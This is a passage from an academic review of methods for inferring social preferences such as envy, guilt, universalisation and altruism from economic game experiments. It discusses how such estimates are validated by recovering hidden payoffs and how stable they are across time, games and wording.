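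People's confidence in their beliefs also affects how they act. Hashidate models people who doubt their own beliefs and so act on more pessimistic ones as a precaution. The player above would cooperate if she put her partner's chance of cooperating at 50%, but would defect if doubt led her to act as though it were 40%. Cooperation can therefore collapse even when everyone's original belief was correct and nobody's altruism has changed.

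These results are mathematical, and Hashidate does not test them on experimental data. The result for players who know each other's altruism needs correcting, because it makes one player's cooperation depend on whether the *other* player is altruistic enough. That cannot be true in general, since a selfish player earns more by defecting however altruistic the partner is. The inequality above shows that the conclusion about beliefs does not rely on this result.

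### Estimating types from eighteen games

The trust games in the table come from van Leeuwen and colleagues' experiment comparing universalisation with envy and guilt. The experiment had many of the features that the original trust game data lack, including several decisions from each person, a range of payoffs and a record of beliefs. The subjects, 136 people at Tilburg University, played six trust games, six ultimatum games and six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each subject made decisions in both roles. The experimenters used neutral labels for the actions and paid 17 euro cents per point, and subjects earned €18.80 on average.

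In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a complete plan specifies a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection, so there are eight possible plans. The other games have four each. Van Leeuwen and colleagues calculated the utility u(x) of every plan x from the subject's stated beliefs and from trial values of α, β and the universalisation weight κ. They then used the logit formula for the probability of each plan:

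P(x) = exp(u(x)/μ) / Σ exp(u(x′)/μ)

Here μ is the noise scale (1/λ), and the sum runs over all plans in that game. The researchers fitted α, β, κ and μ to each subject's 18 plans by maximum likelihood. Because the beliefs come from the subjects, the method does not assume an equilibrium.

For 24 of the 136 subjects, at least one estimate fell outside the range from −2 to 2. Van Leeuwen and colleagues left these subjects out of the main results, reasoning that they chose too erratically or followed a rule the formula doesn't cover. Among the other 112, the average β was 0.15, but individual values ranged from −1.55 to 1.08. Part of this spread must be noise, since each person's four parameters come from only 18 plans.

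A finite mixture model is a compromise between giving everyone the same parameters and giving each person their own. It assumes that the population contains a small number of types, each with its own parameters. If a share φ₁ of people belong to type 1 and φ₂ to type 2, the likelihood of one person's choices is

φ₁f₁ + φ₂f₂

where f₁ and f₂ are the likelihoods of those choices for each type. An algorithm alternates between two steps until the results settle. It calculates how likely each person is to belong to each type, then re-estimates the types with those probabilities as weights. Suppose type 1 makes up 62% of the population, and a person's 18 plans are ten times as likely under type 1 as under type 2. The probability that she belongs to type 1 is then 6.2/(6.2 + 0.38), or 94%.

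The article appeared in 2024, and these estimates come from the revision of November 2023.

| Model | Share | Envy α | Guilt β | Universalisation κ | Noise μ, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 7.2 |
| Two types | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 8.4 |
| | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| Three types | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 8.8 |
| | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 6.5 |
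| | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 3.7 |

One statistical criterion favours two types and another favours three. Both strongly prefer either model to a single "representative" person.

In one of the trust games, repaying gives each player 70 points, while keeping the money gives the second mover 80 and the first mover 20. For a second mover who would invest in the other role and is sure that her partner will invest, repaying changes utility by −10(1 − κ) + 60β + 40κ. The representative person gains 9.4 points of utility by repaying, so with the estimated noise she repays about 79% of the time. In the two-type model, the larger group gains 16 points and usually repays, while the smaller group loses 5 and usually keeps the money. Only about half of the subjects repaid. An engineer who used the representative values would therefore describe a person who usually repays in this game, although a large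 minority of the subjects behaved differently. The smaller group chose neither to invest nor to repay in 83% of the trust games.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested the models by estimating each one on 17 games and predicting the plans in the eighteenth. Random guessing would be right 21% of the time, and pure self-interest was right 49% of the time. No model with a single type did better than self-interest. Models with social preferences were right 53% to 54% of the time with two types and 54% to 56% with three. Estimating each person separately gave about 55% with envy and guilt alone and 59% with reciprocity added. Social preference models therefore beat self-interest only when they allowed for differences between people. Adding universalisation to individual estimates of envy and guilt raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, so the evidence that κ helps predict new choices is much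 weaker than its consistently positive estimates suggest.

### Where the spiteful type came from

The 2019 draft by van Leeuwen and colleagues used the same experiment but described the subjects differently. Its representative person had an α of 0.15, a β of 0.03 and a κ of 0.19. In the two-type model, 37% of people were spiteful, with an α of 0.28 and a β of −0.34, so they disliked being behind and enjoyed being ahead. The abstract of the 2021 version still included a spiteful type, but the 2024 article has none.

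The estimates differ mainly because the draft's headline estimates allowed for risk aversion, whereas the later revision assumes risk neutrality, as the researchers had specified before running the experiment. The draft included risk-neutral estimates as a check, and these were close to the later ones (0.17, 0.25 and 0.10).

An ultimatum game from the experiment shows how the assumption can make a proposer who is indifferent to others look spiteful. The proposer could choose 50 points each, or propose 85 for himself and 15 for the responder. If the responder rejected the unequal split, both got 10. Subjects thought on average that 72% of responders would accept the unequal split, and 40% of subjects chose it. For a risk-neutral proposer with this average belief, the unequal split is worth 64 points on average, so choosing it shows only that his β is below 0.28 (leaving universalisation aside).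 But if the value of money rises with its logarithm, a common way of representing risk aversion, the gamble is worth slightly less than a certain 50 points, and a selfish proposer would choose the equal split. Under the formula, a proposer who takes the gamble must therefore enjoy being ahead, with a β below −0.05.

The November 2023 revision reports all the estimates under logarithmic utility. The representative β falls from 0.24 to −0.01, a change about eight times the standard error of either estimate (0.03). The representative κ doubles to 0.20. A spiteful type reappears, comprising 41% of the subjects, with a β of −0.29.

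It is unclear which version is closer to the truth. The models with logarithmic utility fit the choices considerably better. Fehr and Schmidt also believed that some people enjoy being ahead, and left them out of their model only because they had almost no effect on the equilibria being studied. But people who take the rest of their money into account are unlikely to be this risk-averse over a few euros. Van Leeuwen and colleagues note that loss aversion could produce similar choices. If so, logarithmic utility may fit better because it stands in for another motive, and the negative β could be a side effect of assuming it.

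The evidence that this group dislikes being behind is stronger, since its α is positive whether the analysis assumes risk neutrality or risk aversion, and whether it uses stated or actual beliefs. It remains unclear whether its members are indifferent to being ahead or enjoy it, so anyone who reports a β for them should also report the assumption about risk.

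## Checking the method where the true payoffs are known

Researchers can check estimates of monetary payoffs because the experimenter sets the true amounts, but they have no known values against which to check a person's envy parameter or action bonus. To test a method, a researcher can withhold one payoff from it, infer that payoff from how people played, and compare the result with the real amount. If the method cannot recover a payoff that the players saw, there is little reason to trust its estimates of social preferences.

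### Hiding a payoff in a repeated game

*From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) used this test to compare six ways of inferring payoffs from behaviour. The data come from *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008), which ran 12 two-player games with two actions per player. In every game, the only Nash equilibrium has both players randomising between their actions. The subjects formed 108 groups of eight. They knew all the payoffs, played 200 rounds against randomly chosen members of their group, and saw the other player's choice after each round. These conditions suit equilibrium methods much better than a single round between strangers does.

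In the first game, the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 |
| Down | 9 | 10 |

In one group, column players chose Left 68% of the time and row players chose Up 11% of the time. Suppose a researcher hides the row player's payoff of 10 when the players choose Up and Left, and calls it x. Up then earns 0.68x on average, and Down earns 0.68 × 9 + 0.32 × 10 = 9.32. Equilibrium inversion assumes that these averages are equal, which gives x = 13.7.

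The logit formula of quantal response equilibrium (QRE) instead treats the row players' strong tendency to choose Down as a sign that Down paid more. If λ is the precision of their choices, the condition is

ln(0.11/0.89) = λ(0.68x − 9.32)

and solving it for the hidden payoff gives

x = [9.32 + ln(0.11/0.89)/λ] / 0.68

With Noti's λ of 1.05, the estimate of x is 10.8, which is much closer to the true value of 10. The estimate depends heavily on λ, falling to 7.6 with a λ of 0.5 and rising to 12.7 with a λ of 3.

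*A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017) proposes a method that does not assume an equilibrium. A player's regret is how much more she would have earned per round by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. For each candidate value of x, the researcher calculates what the row players' regret would have been if that value were true. In this group, regret would have been 0.33 points if x were 10, 0.12 if it were 13 and 1.47 if it were 16. The estimate is an average of all the candidates, each weighted by exp(−3 × regret). Regret rises steeply above 13 and only gently below it, so the average is lower, at 10.2.

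We can compare the three methods more fully by hiding each of the row player's other payoffs in turn, using the same frequencies and whole-number candidates from 0 to 22.

| Hidden payoff | True value | Nash | QRE | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | 10 | 13.7 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Up, Right | 0 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Down, Left | 9 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Down, Right | 10 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 7.6 |

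Quantal regret estimates the payoff for Up and Right poorly. The players reached that outcome in only 4% of rounds, so regret is almost the same for every candidate payoff between 0 and 8, and the averaging pulls the estimate well above zero.

### How the methods compare

Noti also tested three other models of how people settle into a pattern of play. In an action-sampling equilibrium, each player recalls 12 of the other side's moves and chooses the best response to them. In the game above, the row player chooses Up if Left came up more than 120/(x + 1) times in the 12. The estimate of x is 11, which predicts that row players choose Up 14% of the time, the closest this model gets to the observed 11%. In a payoff-sampling equilibrium, a player recalls six payoffs from each of her own actions and picks the action with the higher total. In an impulse-balance equilibrium, a player who could have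 earned more by switching feels a pull towards the other action. Losses count double, and the pulls in the two directions balance on average.

Noti hid each of the eight payoffs in turn for all 108 groups. The payoffs ranged from 0 to 22 points. The root mean squared error in the table gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Average error | Estimates within 3 points |
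|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82% |
| QRE | 2.82 | 2.25 | 83% |
| Nash | 3.41 | 2.99 | 69% |

Nash inversion is clearly the worst, even with experienced players. The order of the others is less certain, because quantal regret's lead over the four behavioural equilibria is statistically significant only against impulse balance. Quantal regret seldom makes a very large error, while the behavioural equilibria are more often close to the true payoff but sometimes far from it.

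The methods also had help in this test that a researcher measuring social preferences would not have. Selten and Chmura point out that no theory determines the λ in QRE, so it has to come from data. The value of 1.05 best fits choices in these same 12 games when the payoffs are known, and the sample sizes of 12 and six also come from fitting these games. Quantal regret depended less on this fitting, because its weight of 3 came from a rule of thumb, and Noti got similar results by choosing the weight on 11 games and testing it on the twelfth. But Noti restricted the estimates from every method to between 0 and 22, the lowest and highest payoffs in the experiment, and nobody knows the corresponding limits for an action bonus. Widening the range to as much as 40 increased all the errors and made impulse balance worse than Nash.

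A model that predicts choices well does not necessarily recover payoffs well. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) corrected some errors in Selten and Chmura's analysis and found that the four behavioural equilibria predicted play about equally well. When Noti used them to infer payoffs, the two sampling methods had significantly lower errors than impulse balance.

Nisan and Noti ran a similar test with auctions for advertising space. Each of 120 bidders had a value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, and took part in 1,500 auctions. Half of them played under rules that make it best to bid one's true value whatever the others do, so a researcher should be able to take a bidder's average bid as their value. These estimates were off by 5.4 coins on average and were within 6 coins for only 62% of bidders. If the five values were equally common, guessing 33 every time would have been within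 6 coins for 60%. Quantal regret was within 6 coins for 82%, with an average error of 3.4 coins. Assuming that people take their best action can therefore be a poor way to learn their values, even where theory clearly identifies that action.

### People who play only once

The subjects who produced the trust game data had no rounds to learn from. In *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023) tested how well payoffs can be recovered from initial play, the choices people make when they have not played a game before. In their main experiment, 185 people recruited online each played 24 different games once, with three actions per player.

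The participants saw ordinary payoffs in points. Afterwards, the researchers rewrote each payoff as an "allocation game", in which a player receives x units of an imaginary good and a payment of p. If each unit is worth v, the payoff is

u = vx + p

If v is 20, for instance, 60 points could become two units worth 20 each (x = 2) and a payment of 20 (p = 20). The researchers then hid v and estimated it from the choices and the values of x and p. They could repeat this for five values of v using the same choices each time, with 25 random rewritings of the games per value.

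The payments let us estimate the value, v, separately from the noise parameter, λ. Without them, choices depend only on λ multiplied by v, so doubling v and halving λ leaves the choices unchanged. When Chui and colleagues left the payments out, their best model estimated v at about 54, although the true value was 5.

They compared models that combine strategic players, who respond to what others are likely to do, with non-strategic players, who do not. Some models use a cognitive hierarchy, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason and each responds only to players who reason fewer steps ahead. The non-strategic players choose at random in some models and follow a mixture of rules of thumb in others, such as picking the action with the highest possible payoff for oneself, the best worst case, the largest possible total for both players or the smallest possible gap between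 their payoffs. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value.

| Strategic players | Non-strategic players | v = 5 | v = 20 | v = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | None | 1,041% | 64% | 20% |
| QRE | None | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| QRE | Random | 827% | 37% | 10% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | Random | 193% | 12% | 8% |
| QRE | Rules of thumb | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | Rules of thumb | 6% | 5% | 5% |
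| None | Rules of thumb | 13% | 12% | 12% |

Chui and colleagues conclude that both Nash equilibrium and QRE can give inaccurate values. The evidence against Nash is very strong, while plain QRE's estimates were off by 10% to 14%, which might be good enough for some purposes. Adding random players to QRE made its estimates far less accurate when v was low, perhaps because any choice that didn't fit could then be treated as random.

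The rules of thumb helped because a player's choice can reveal a value even when she has not thought about her opponent. If she picks the action with the highest possible payoff, her choice can depend on v. Modelling her as random discards this information, and modelling all players as strategic wrongly treats her choice as a response to what others will probably do. Chui and colleagues combined QRE with rules of thumb and estimated that 42% to 58% of players were non-strategic in games like these.

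The same misreading could affect the first mover's bonus in the trust game. A first mover who looks only at the best possible outcome will pass, because $15 is more than $10. He need not care about the second mover or have any view on whether she will repay. His choice would still enter the equations as evidence about the value he places on trusting.

Two of the rules of thumb also look a lot like social preferences. Picking the action with the largest possible total resembles the concern for the total in Charness and Rabin's formula, and picking the one with the smallest gap resembles Fehr and Schmidt's dislike of inequality. Chui and colleagues treat these rules as simple ways of choosing, while other researchers would treat the same behaviour as a preference. Including these rules made the estimates of v more accurate but did not settle which description is right.

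### Recovering altruism from simulated agents

In all these tests the hidden quantity is a player's own payoff. Estimates of altruism itself can be checked against true values only by creating agents with a known amount of it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) did this in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*. They estimated the agents' altruism using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from a long sequence of its actions. Their problem is harder than the economists' in one respect, because they must also infer what the agents want for themselves.

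Each agent i has an intrinsic reward rᵢ, which is what it would pursue if it ignored everyone else, and an altruism weight aᵢ. In a group of n agents, its full reward is

Rᵢ = rᵢ + [aᵢ/(n − 1)] × (the sum of the other agents' intrinsic rewards)

An agent with a weight of 1 values the others' average reward as much as its own, and an agent with a negative weight prefers that average to be lower.

Observing one fixed group is often not enough to separate a person's own enjoyment of an action from their altruism. A cook who regularly passes tomatoes to a colleague may enjoy passing them, or she may want the colleague to do well. If the colleague gains 3 from each tomato, passing one is worth r + 3a to the cook, where r is her own enjoyment and a is the weight she gives to the colleague's benefit. A researcher who infers a total of 2.5 cannot tell whether r is 2.5 and a is 0, or r is 1 and a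 is 0.5. If the cook then works with someone who gains only 1 from a tomato, and the total falls to 1.5, the two equations give an r of 1 and an a of 0.5.

In practice the colleagues' benefits are unknown too, so the researcher has to see every agent in more than one group. Villin and Dimitrakakis's theorem assumes that agents play a QRE with a known level of noise. With one more agent than the game needs, the researcher can observe each agent in two different groups. If the agents behave differently enough across those groups, only one set of altruism weights fits their behaviour, and the intrinsic rewards are known up to an added constant. In the proof, Villin and Dimitrakakis rule out, one at a time, three ways that other changes might hide a change in altruism. They assert that no combination of the three would work either, but do not work through the combinations.

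Simulated agents playing a QRE generated all the behaviour in their experiments, including that of the "chefs" in a cooking game. The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 possible situations and five actions, and altruism weights between −5 and 5. In the table, random guessing would produce an error of 1. Every method had the same total amount of data, whether from one group or several.

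| Method | Altruism error, several groups | Altruism error, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the agents' strategies, then their rewards | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Infer rewards directly, assuming QRE | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL, an existing method | – | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL, an existing method | – | 3.313 |

Varying the groups reduced the best method's error by a factor of about 15. The direct method did surprisingly well with one group, but it benefited from assuming the same kind of behaviour that had generated the data, and it was much less reliable in four-player games. In the cooking game, three chefs, all selfish or mildly hostile, worked in pairs. Using all three pairs instead of one reduced the best method's error in estimating altruism from 0.076 to 0.008. The researchers could then generate behaviour at other levels of altruism.

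In the 2025 preprint of their paper, Villin and Dimitrakakis report that, even with simulated agents, recovery became difficult when the agents acted almost at random or almost without error. Recovery was also worse when the initial assumptions about rewards were too narrow or too loose. Estimates of altruism were more sensitive to such choices than estimates of intrinsic rewards.

The experiments show that the calculation works on agents that fit the model, but they do not test whether people fit it. The model assumes that everyone knows what the others want and that an agent is equally altruistic towards everybody, whatever they have done. The second movers did not behave like this, since they chose an equal split more often after a voluntary pass than after a forced one. Experimenters could still borrow the idea of varying the groups. Economists usually pair strangers anonymously, but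 matching the same person with partners who gain different amounts from her help would show how much her choices depend on those gains.

### Can a recovered payoff reveal a motive?

A method can recover a hidden payoff accurately and still be wrong about why people acted as they did. Six of Selten and Chmura's games, including the one worked through above, are constant-sum, meaning that the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount C. An altruist's utility in such a game is

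πᵢ + a(C − πᵢ) = (1 − a)πᵢ + aC

The last term is the same for every outcome, so altruism only shrinks the differences between outcomes, which has the same effect as lowering λ. Players with an altruism weight of 0.3 and a λ of 1.5 would choose each action exactly as often as selfish players with a λ of 1.05. The QRE formula would recover the hidden payoff equally well from either group, so its accuracy is no evidence that the players were selfish.

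Merlo and Palfrey (2013), in *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery*, found the same limit with real data. They ran a laboratory election in which each member of the winning party earned 1 point and each voter had a private cost of voting. The costs were spread evenly between zero and a maximum. They hid this maximum and then estimated it with four models of why people vote, all of which used QRE to allow for errors in voters' choices.

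The selfish model, in which people vote if their chance of changing the result is worth the cost, recovered the hidden maximum reasonably well. So did an altruistic model, in which they also count the benefit to the rest of their party. An ethical model, in which people follow the rule that would be best for their party if every member followed it, greatly overestimated the maximum. This model is close to the idea behind the universalisation weight κ. A model in which voting has a fixed value of its own, like the action bonus K, came in between.

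The test therefore gave a reason to doubt one formula, at least in this setting, but it could not distinguish selfishness from altruism. Its result also conflicted with research Merlo and Palfrey cite on local referendums in Texas, where an ethical model reproduced most features of the voting data. Nobody knew the true costs there, so the good fit could not show whether the model had them right.

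A more direct check would add a known social payoff. An experimenter could pay the second mover in a trust game an extra 50 cents for every dollar the first mover receives, and hide this from whoever analyses the data. If the method works, the estimated altruism weight should be 0.5 higher than in an identical group without the payment. This result would show that the method can detect a change in how much one person gains from another's income. It would not show what produced the weight in the unpaid group, since concern for the other player, habit and a wish to look good could all contribute.

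## Testing whether the estimate is stable

An accurate estimate may hold only for the conditions of the experiment. The subjects played on one day, with one set of instructions and one kind of partner. Anyone who wants to treat the result as a lasting value needs to know which of these conditions can change without changing the estimate. Researchers need to check five kinds of stability, each with its own comparison.

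| Stability | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| Over time | The same people make the same choices months apart |
| Across games | Estimates from some games predict the same people's choices in others |
| Across descriptions | Payoffs and information stay the same, and only the wording changes |
| Across institutions | The same people decide alone, bargain or compete, and the analysis allows for the different incentives |
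| Across counterparts | The game stays the same, but a different kind of person, or a machine, is on the other side |

A stable estimate requires the parameter to stay the same, even when behaviour changes. Someone with a fixed altruism weight gives less when giving becomes more expensive, and a first mover with fixed values stops trusting if he expects less in return. Comparing the same people also matters, because a group average can stay constant while some people become more generous and others more selfish.

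### Three months later

The best evidence for stability over time comes from *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018), in which students in Zurich made the same 117 choices in February and May 2010. Each choice was between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, and the cost of raising or lowering the stranger's payoff varied. In 39 choices, the stranger had done nothing beforehand. In the other 78, the student decided what to do if the stranger had just passed up a division that was worse for the student (a kind act) or better (an unkind one).

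Bruhin and colleagues' formula puts a weight w on the stranger's payoff and 1 − w on the student's own, so she would pay up to w/(1 − w) dollars to give the stranger $1. The weight can depend on whether she is ahead or behind, and it can change after a kind or unkind act. When they estimated one set of weights for all the students, the weight when ahead went from 0.261 in February to 0.245 in May, and the weight when behind went from 0.083 to 0.098. Neither change was statistically significant. The extra weight after a kind act fell significantly, so the response to kindness was less stable than the concern for payoffs.

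They also sorted the students into three types.

| Type | Share of students | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | Pays up to 86¢ to give $1 | Pays up to 19¢ to give $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | Pays up to 15¢ to give $1 | Pays up to 7¢ to give $1 |
| Averse to being behind | About 10% | No significant concern | Pays up to 78¢ to take $1 away |

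The types had similar parameters in both sessions, and individual students' types were also stable. When Bruhin and colleagues used two or four types instead of three, the parameters changed markedly between sessions. They treated stability as one sign that they had the right number of types, so the stability of the three types is partly a result of how they chose the model. This is less of a concern because a separate measure of how cleanly the students divided into types also supported using three in both sessions. They excluded 14 of the 174 returning students whose choices were too inconsistent, but the main results were similar with them included.

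### From one game to another

In May the same students also played ten trust games, in which the cost of repaying varied, and two games in which they could reward or punish another player. Bruhin and colleagues used the types to predict what each student would do. The predictions were considerably better than ones based on demographic and personality measures. They were almost as good as predictions from each student's own parameters, even though the three types need only 12 preference parameters and separate estimates for 160 students need 640. The predictions failed in one respect, because students who were averse to being behind repaid trust when the cost was moderate, although they were predicted never to do so.

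The types predict behaviour less well in the trust game that produced the $7 estimate. Repaying there costs the second mover $1 for every dollar the first mover gets. A strong altruist would normally pay at most 86 cents to give the first mover a dollar, but after a kind act she would pay up to $1.59, so she repays. The other two types keep the money. Ignoring error, about 40% of second movers should therefore repay, but 67% did. The stakes and the subjects were different, but anyone relying on the estimates would need them to hold across such differences.

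Other research supports the idea of a general cooperative tendency. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*, found that people who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and to do so again months later. Cooperation was not associated with willingness to punish. Similarly, a large experiment by Chapman and colleagues, which Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) describe in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, found that eight standard measures of social behaviour fell into three virtually unrelated groups: altruism, punishment and inequity aversion.

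A person can be reliably cooperative without having one stable set of Fehr–Schmidt parameters. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) tested those parameters by having the same people play an ultimatum game, a modified dictator game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They estimated each person's envy and guilt from the first two games and compared the estimates with that person's other choices. Inequity aversion predicted the group's behaviour with some success but was much less successful for individuals.

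Measurement noise can make individual estimates inconsistent even when people's preferences are stable. If half the variation in each of two measurements is noise, their correlation will be only 0.5 even when the underlying trait never changes. An experiment with 117 choices per person is therefore much more likely to detect stability than one that infers a parameter from a single decision. In both sets of results, group-level estimates carry over better than individual ones. This is somewhat reassuring for forecasting average behaviour, but learning a particular person's values requires many more observations.

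### The same money in different circumstances

Besides collecting the data behind the $7 estimate, Smith and Wilson ran several variants of the game, and the results cast doubt on a fixed bonus for repaying. The third row of the table comes from their game with smaller stakes, in which the cooperative option paid each player $25.

| What the experimenters changed | Chose the cooperative option before | After |
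|---|---|---|
| Players knew both sides' payoffs, then only their own | 67% (14 of 21) | 20% (3 of 15) |
| Second movers chose after the pass, then committed in advance | 67% (14 of 21) | 47% (20 of 43) |
| First movers passed voluntarily, then had to pass | 65% | 33% |

The fall to 20% is the largest and is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.006 on an ordinary two-sample test), but it is only weak evidence against stable social preferences. With private payoffs, the second mover did not know what either option would give the first mover, so even one who cared a great deal about the first mover's payoff could not have acted on that concern. The result does count against a bonus for the action itself, because the action was the same and most people stopped choosing it.

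Missing information cannot explain the effect of committing in advance, but that effect may be due to chance. The forced pass is the most informative variant because it changed neither the second mover's options nor what she knew about the payoffs.

The Zurich types cannot easily reproduce the fall from 65% to 33%. Choosing the equal split costs the second mover $5 and gives the first mover $10, so each dollar given costs 50 cents. Strong altruists would pay that whether or not the pass was voluntary, and the other two types would not pay it in either case, so the predicted share of second movers choosing the equal split is roughly 40% both times. A stronger response to kindness could explain the fall, but the estimated response to kindness changed more between February and May than any other part of the Zurich estimates.

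Smith and Wilson think no adjustment of this kind will solve the problem. They begin by arguing that economists have confused "if" with "if and only if". If people have social preferences, they will sometimes be generous, but it does not follow that generous people must have social preferences.

Their alternative comes from Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), in which people learn from experience what others approve of and judge their own conduct as an impartial spectator would. They want both to receive praise and to deserve it. A deliberate kindness calls for a reward, so a second mover who keeps the money after a voluntary pass has behaved badly. A first mover who had to pass has earned no reward. When the payoffs are private, neither player can tell whether the other has been kind. Repayment also fell when no one else could find out what a second mover had done, which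 may mean that the desire to deserve praise was weaker than the desire to receive it.

Smith and Wilson support this view with evidence that circumstances matter more than stakes. In one experiment they cite, multiplying the money in an ultimatum game by ten did not significantly affect choices, while changing the context had a large effect. A formula based only on payoffs would predict something closer to the reverse.

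Their account is weak in that it predicts very little. They sketch a formula in which an action's appeal depends on whether it deserves praise, whether it will receive praise, and what it pays. The weight of each varies with the circumstances, and a formula whose weights can vary freely will fit almost any result. They accept that Adam Smith's theory makes no specific prediction for the trust game. An impartial spectator might disapprove of keeping the $40, but might also reason that everyone knew the rules and agreed to play.

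Their objection therefore applies much more strongly to treating K as a value than to using it for prediction. They allow that a utility function might reproduce, case by case, the choices that a rule of conduct produces. But a function fitted to one case can fail in the next, because a person following a rule will respond to features of the situation that the function omits.

### The same payoffs in different words

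Changing only the wording is a cleaner test because the money, the players and the order of moves stay the same. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024) did this in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (a "lemon" is a product the seller knows to be faulty). They asked 453 people in Toulouse to make two rounds of 20 choices. In each choice, participants could leave their own and another person's sums of money unchanged, or increase their own at the expense of the other person, who already had less.

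Some instructions called the options X and Y, while others called them "Not Sell" and "Sell", described the two people as a seller and a buyer, and explained that the good had a defect. The experimenters also varied whether they mentioned that roles would be assigned at random. The table gives the average number of selfish choices out of 20.

| | Neutral wording | Market wording |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the other role | 8.9 | 11.7 |
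| Told that they might get either role | 6.5 | 8.2 |

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe then estimated the guilt parameter β and the universalisation weight κ. The estimate of β was 0.194 with the neutral wording and 0.099 with the market wording, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009). The estimate of κ hardly changed, at 0.258 and 0.228 (p = 0.72).

This difference in guilt is large enough to reverse a choice. In one of the 20 decisions, selling would earn the seller 50 cents and cost the buyer €2.50, widening the gap between them by €3. With a β of 0.194, the wider gap feels to the seller like a loss of 58 cents, so she does not sell. With a β of 0.099, it feels like a loss of 30 cents, so she sells. An engineer who measured guilt with X and Y and used the result in a shop would overestimate how reluctant people are to sell the faulty product.

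There are two reasons for caution. First, these estimates come only from people who changed at least one choice when the experimenters mentioned the other role, and the difference in guilt was no longer significant in a narrower sample that left out people whose changes mostly went against the theory. Second, among people who had seen only one wording, the market description raised selfish choices by 14 percentage points when the instructions did not mention the other role, but by a statistically insignificant 3 points when they did.

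The stability of κ is also less reassuring than it looks. The model assumes that universalisation affects choices only when people know that they could have had either role. The roles were random in every version, but the instructions drew attention to this in only some of them. So κ stays the same between the two wordings only because the model includes or excludes it depending on another sentence in the instructions. In the example above, the seller who takes the 50 cents would refuse it if reminded that she could have been the buyer, because universalisation would add 57 cents of reluctance (a κ of 0.228 times the buyer's €2.50).

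Capraro and colleagues review many other effects of this kind. People turn down ultimatum offers more often when the instructions call this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they call it "reducing the proposer's payoff". When people choose between an equal split among three players and an unequal split with a larger total, they choose the unequal split more often if it is called "more generous" and less often if the equal split is called "more fair".

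Experiments have not consistently reproduced every reported effect. Some experimenters found that people left the recipient more money when the task was to take money instead of give it, but several others did not. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite a well-known experiment in which people cooperated more in the "community game" than in the "Wall Street game", although the payoffs were identical. They also cite experiments in which wording had little or no effect. The effects seem most reliable when the words suggest that one option is morally right.

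Adding an option that most people do not use can also change their choices. John List gave dictators $10 and recipients $5, and let the dictators give away up to $5. About 70% gave something. When List also allowed them to take $1 from the recipient, only 20% took it, but the most common choice became giving nothing. Some people must have preferred giving in the first version and keeping in the second, which no fixed ranking of the outcomes can explain. In another experiment, some dictators paid $1 to avoid playing, although they could have played and kept everything.

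### When people have to compete

The effect of changing the institution is harder to interpret, because competition alters which choices pay off. People may therefore act differently even if their values stay the same, and the change can be large. In an ultimatum experiment that Smith and Wilson describe, a seller auctioned one item and then offered a second to the runner-up at a take-it-or-leave-it price. With two bidders, buyers rejected only 12 of 273 offers, although the typical accepted offer left them a profit of 61 cents.

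Another experiment compared an ordinary ultimatum game over $1.50 with a legal dispute in which settling out of court saved the two sides $1.50. The typical offer was 75 cents in the ordinary game and 12 cents in the dispute. Responders rejected every offer of up to 25 cents in the ordinary game but only 23% of similar offers in the dispute.

Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, rejecting 25 cents out of $1.50 implies an envy parameter α above 0.25, and accepting it implies one below 0.25, so the two settings would give quite different distributions of envy. Part of the difference could come from the other payments in the dispute, which affected who was ahead overall. Smith and Wilson's explanation is that a defendant who offers a small settlement is sensibly avoiding a cost, whereas a proposer who offers a small share of a windfall is being mean.

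Byambadalai, Ma and Wiesen (2023), in *Changing Preferences*, tried to separate a change in values from a change in incentives. They asked 361 people in Cologne to act as doctors and choose a quality of care, q, from 0 to 10. A doctor received a price p for each patient and paid a cost of cq². The patient's benefit was bq, which the experimenters paid to a charity that funded real eye operations. Each person chose as a monopolist with 100 patients, in competition with one other doctor, and with three. Doctors who offered higher quality attracted more patients.

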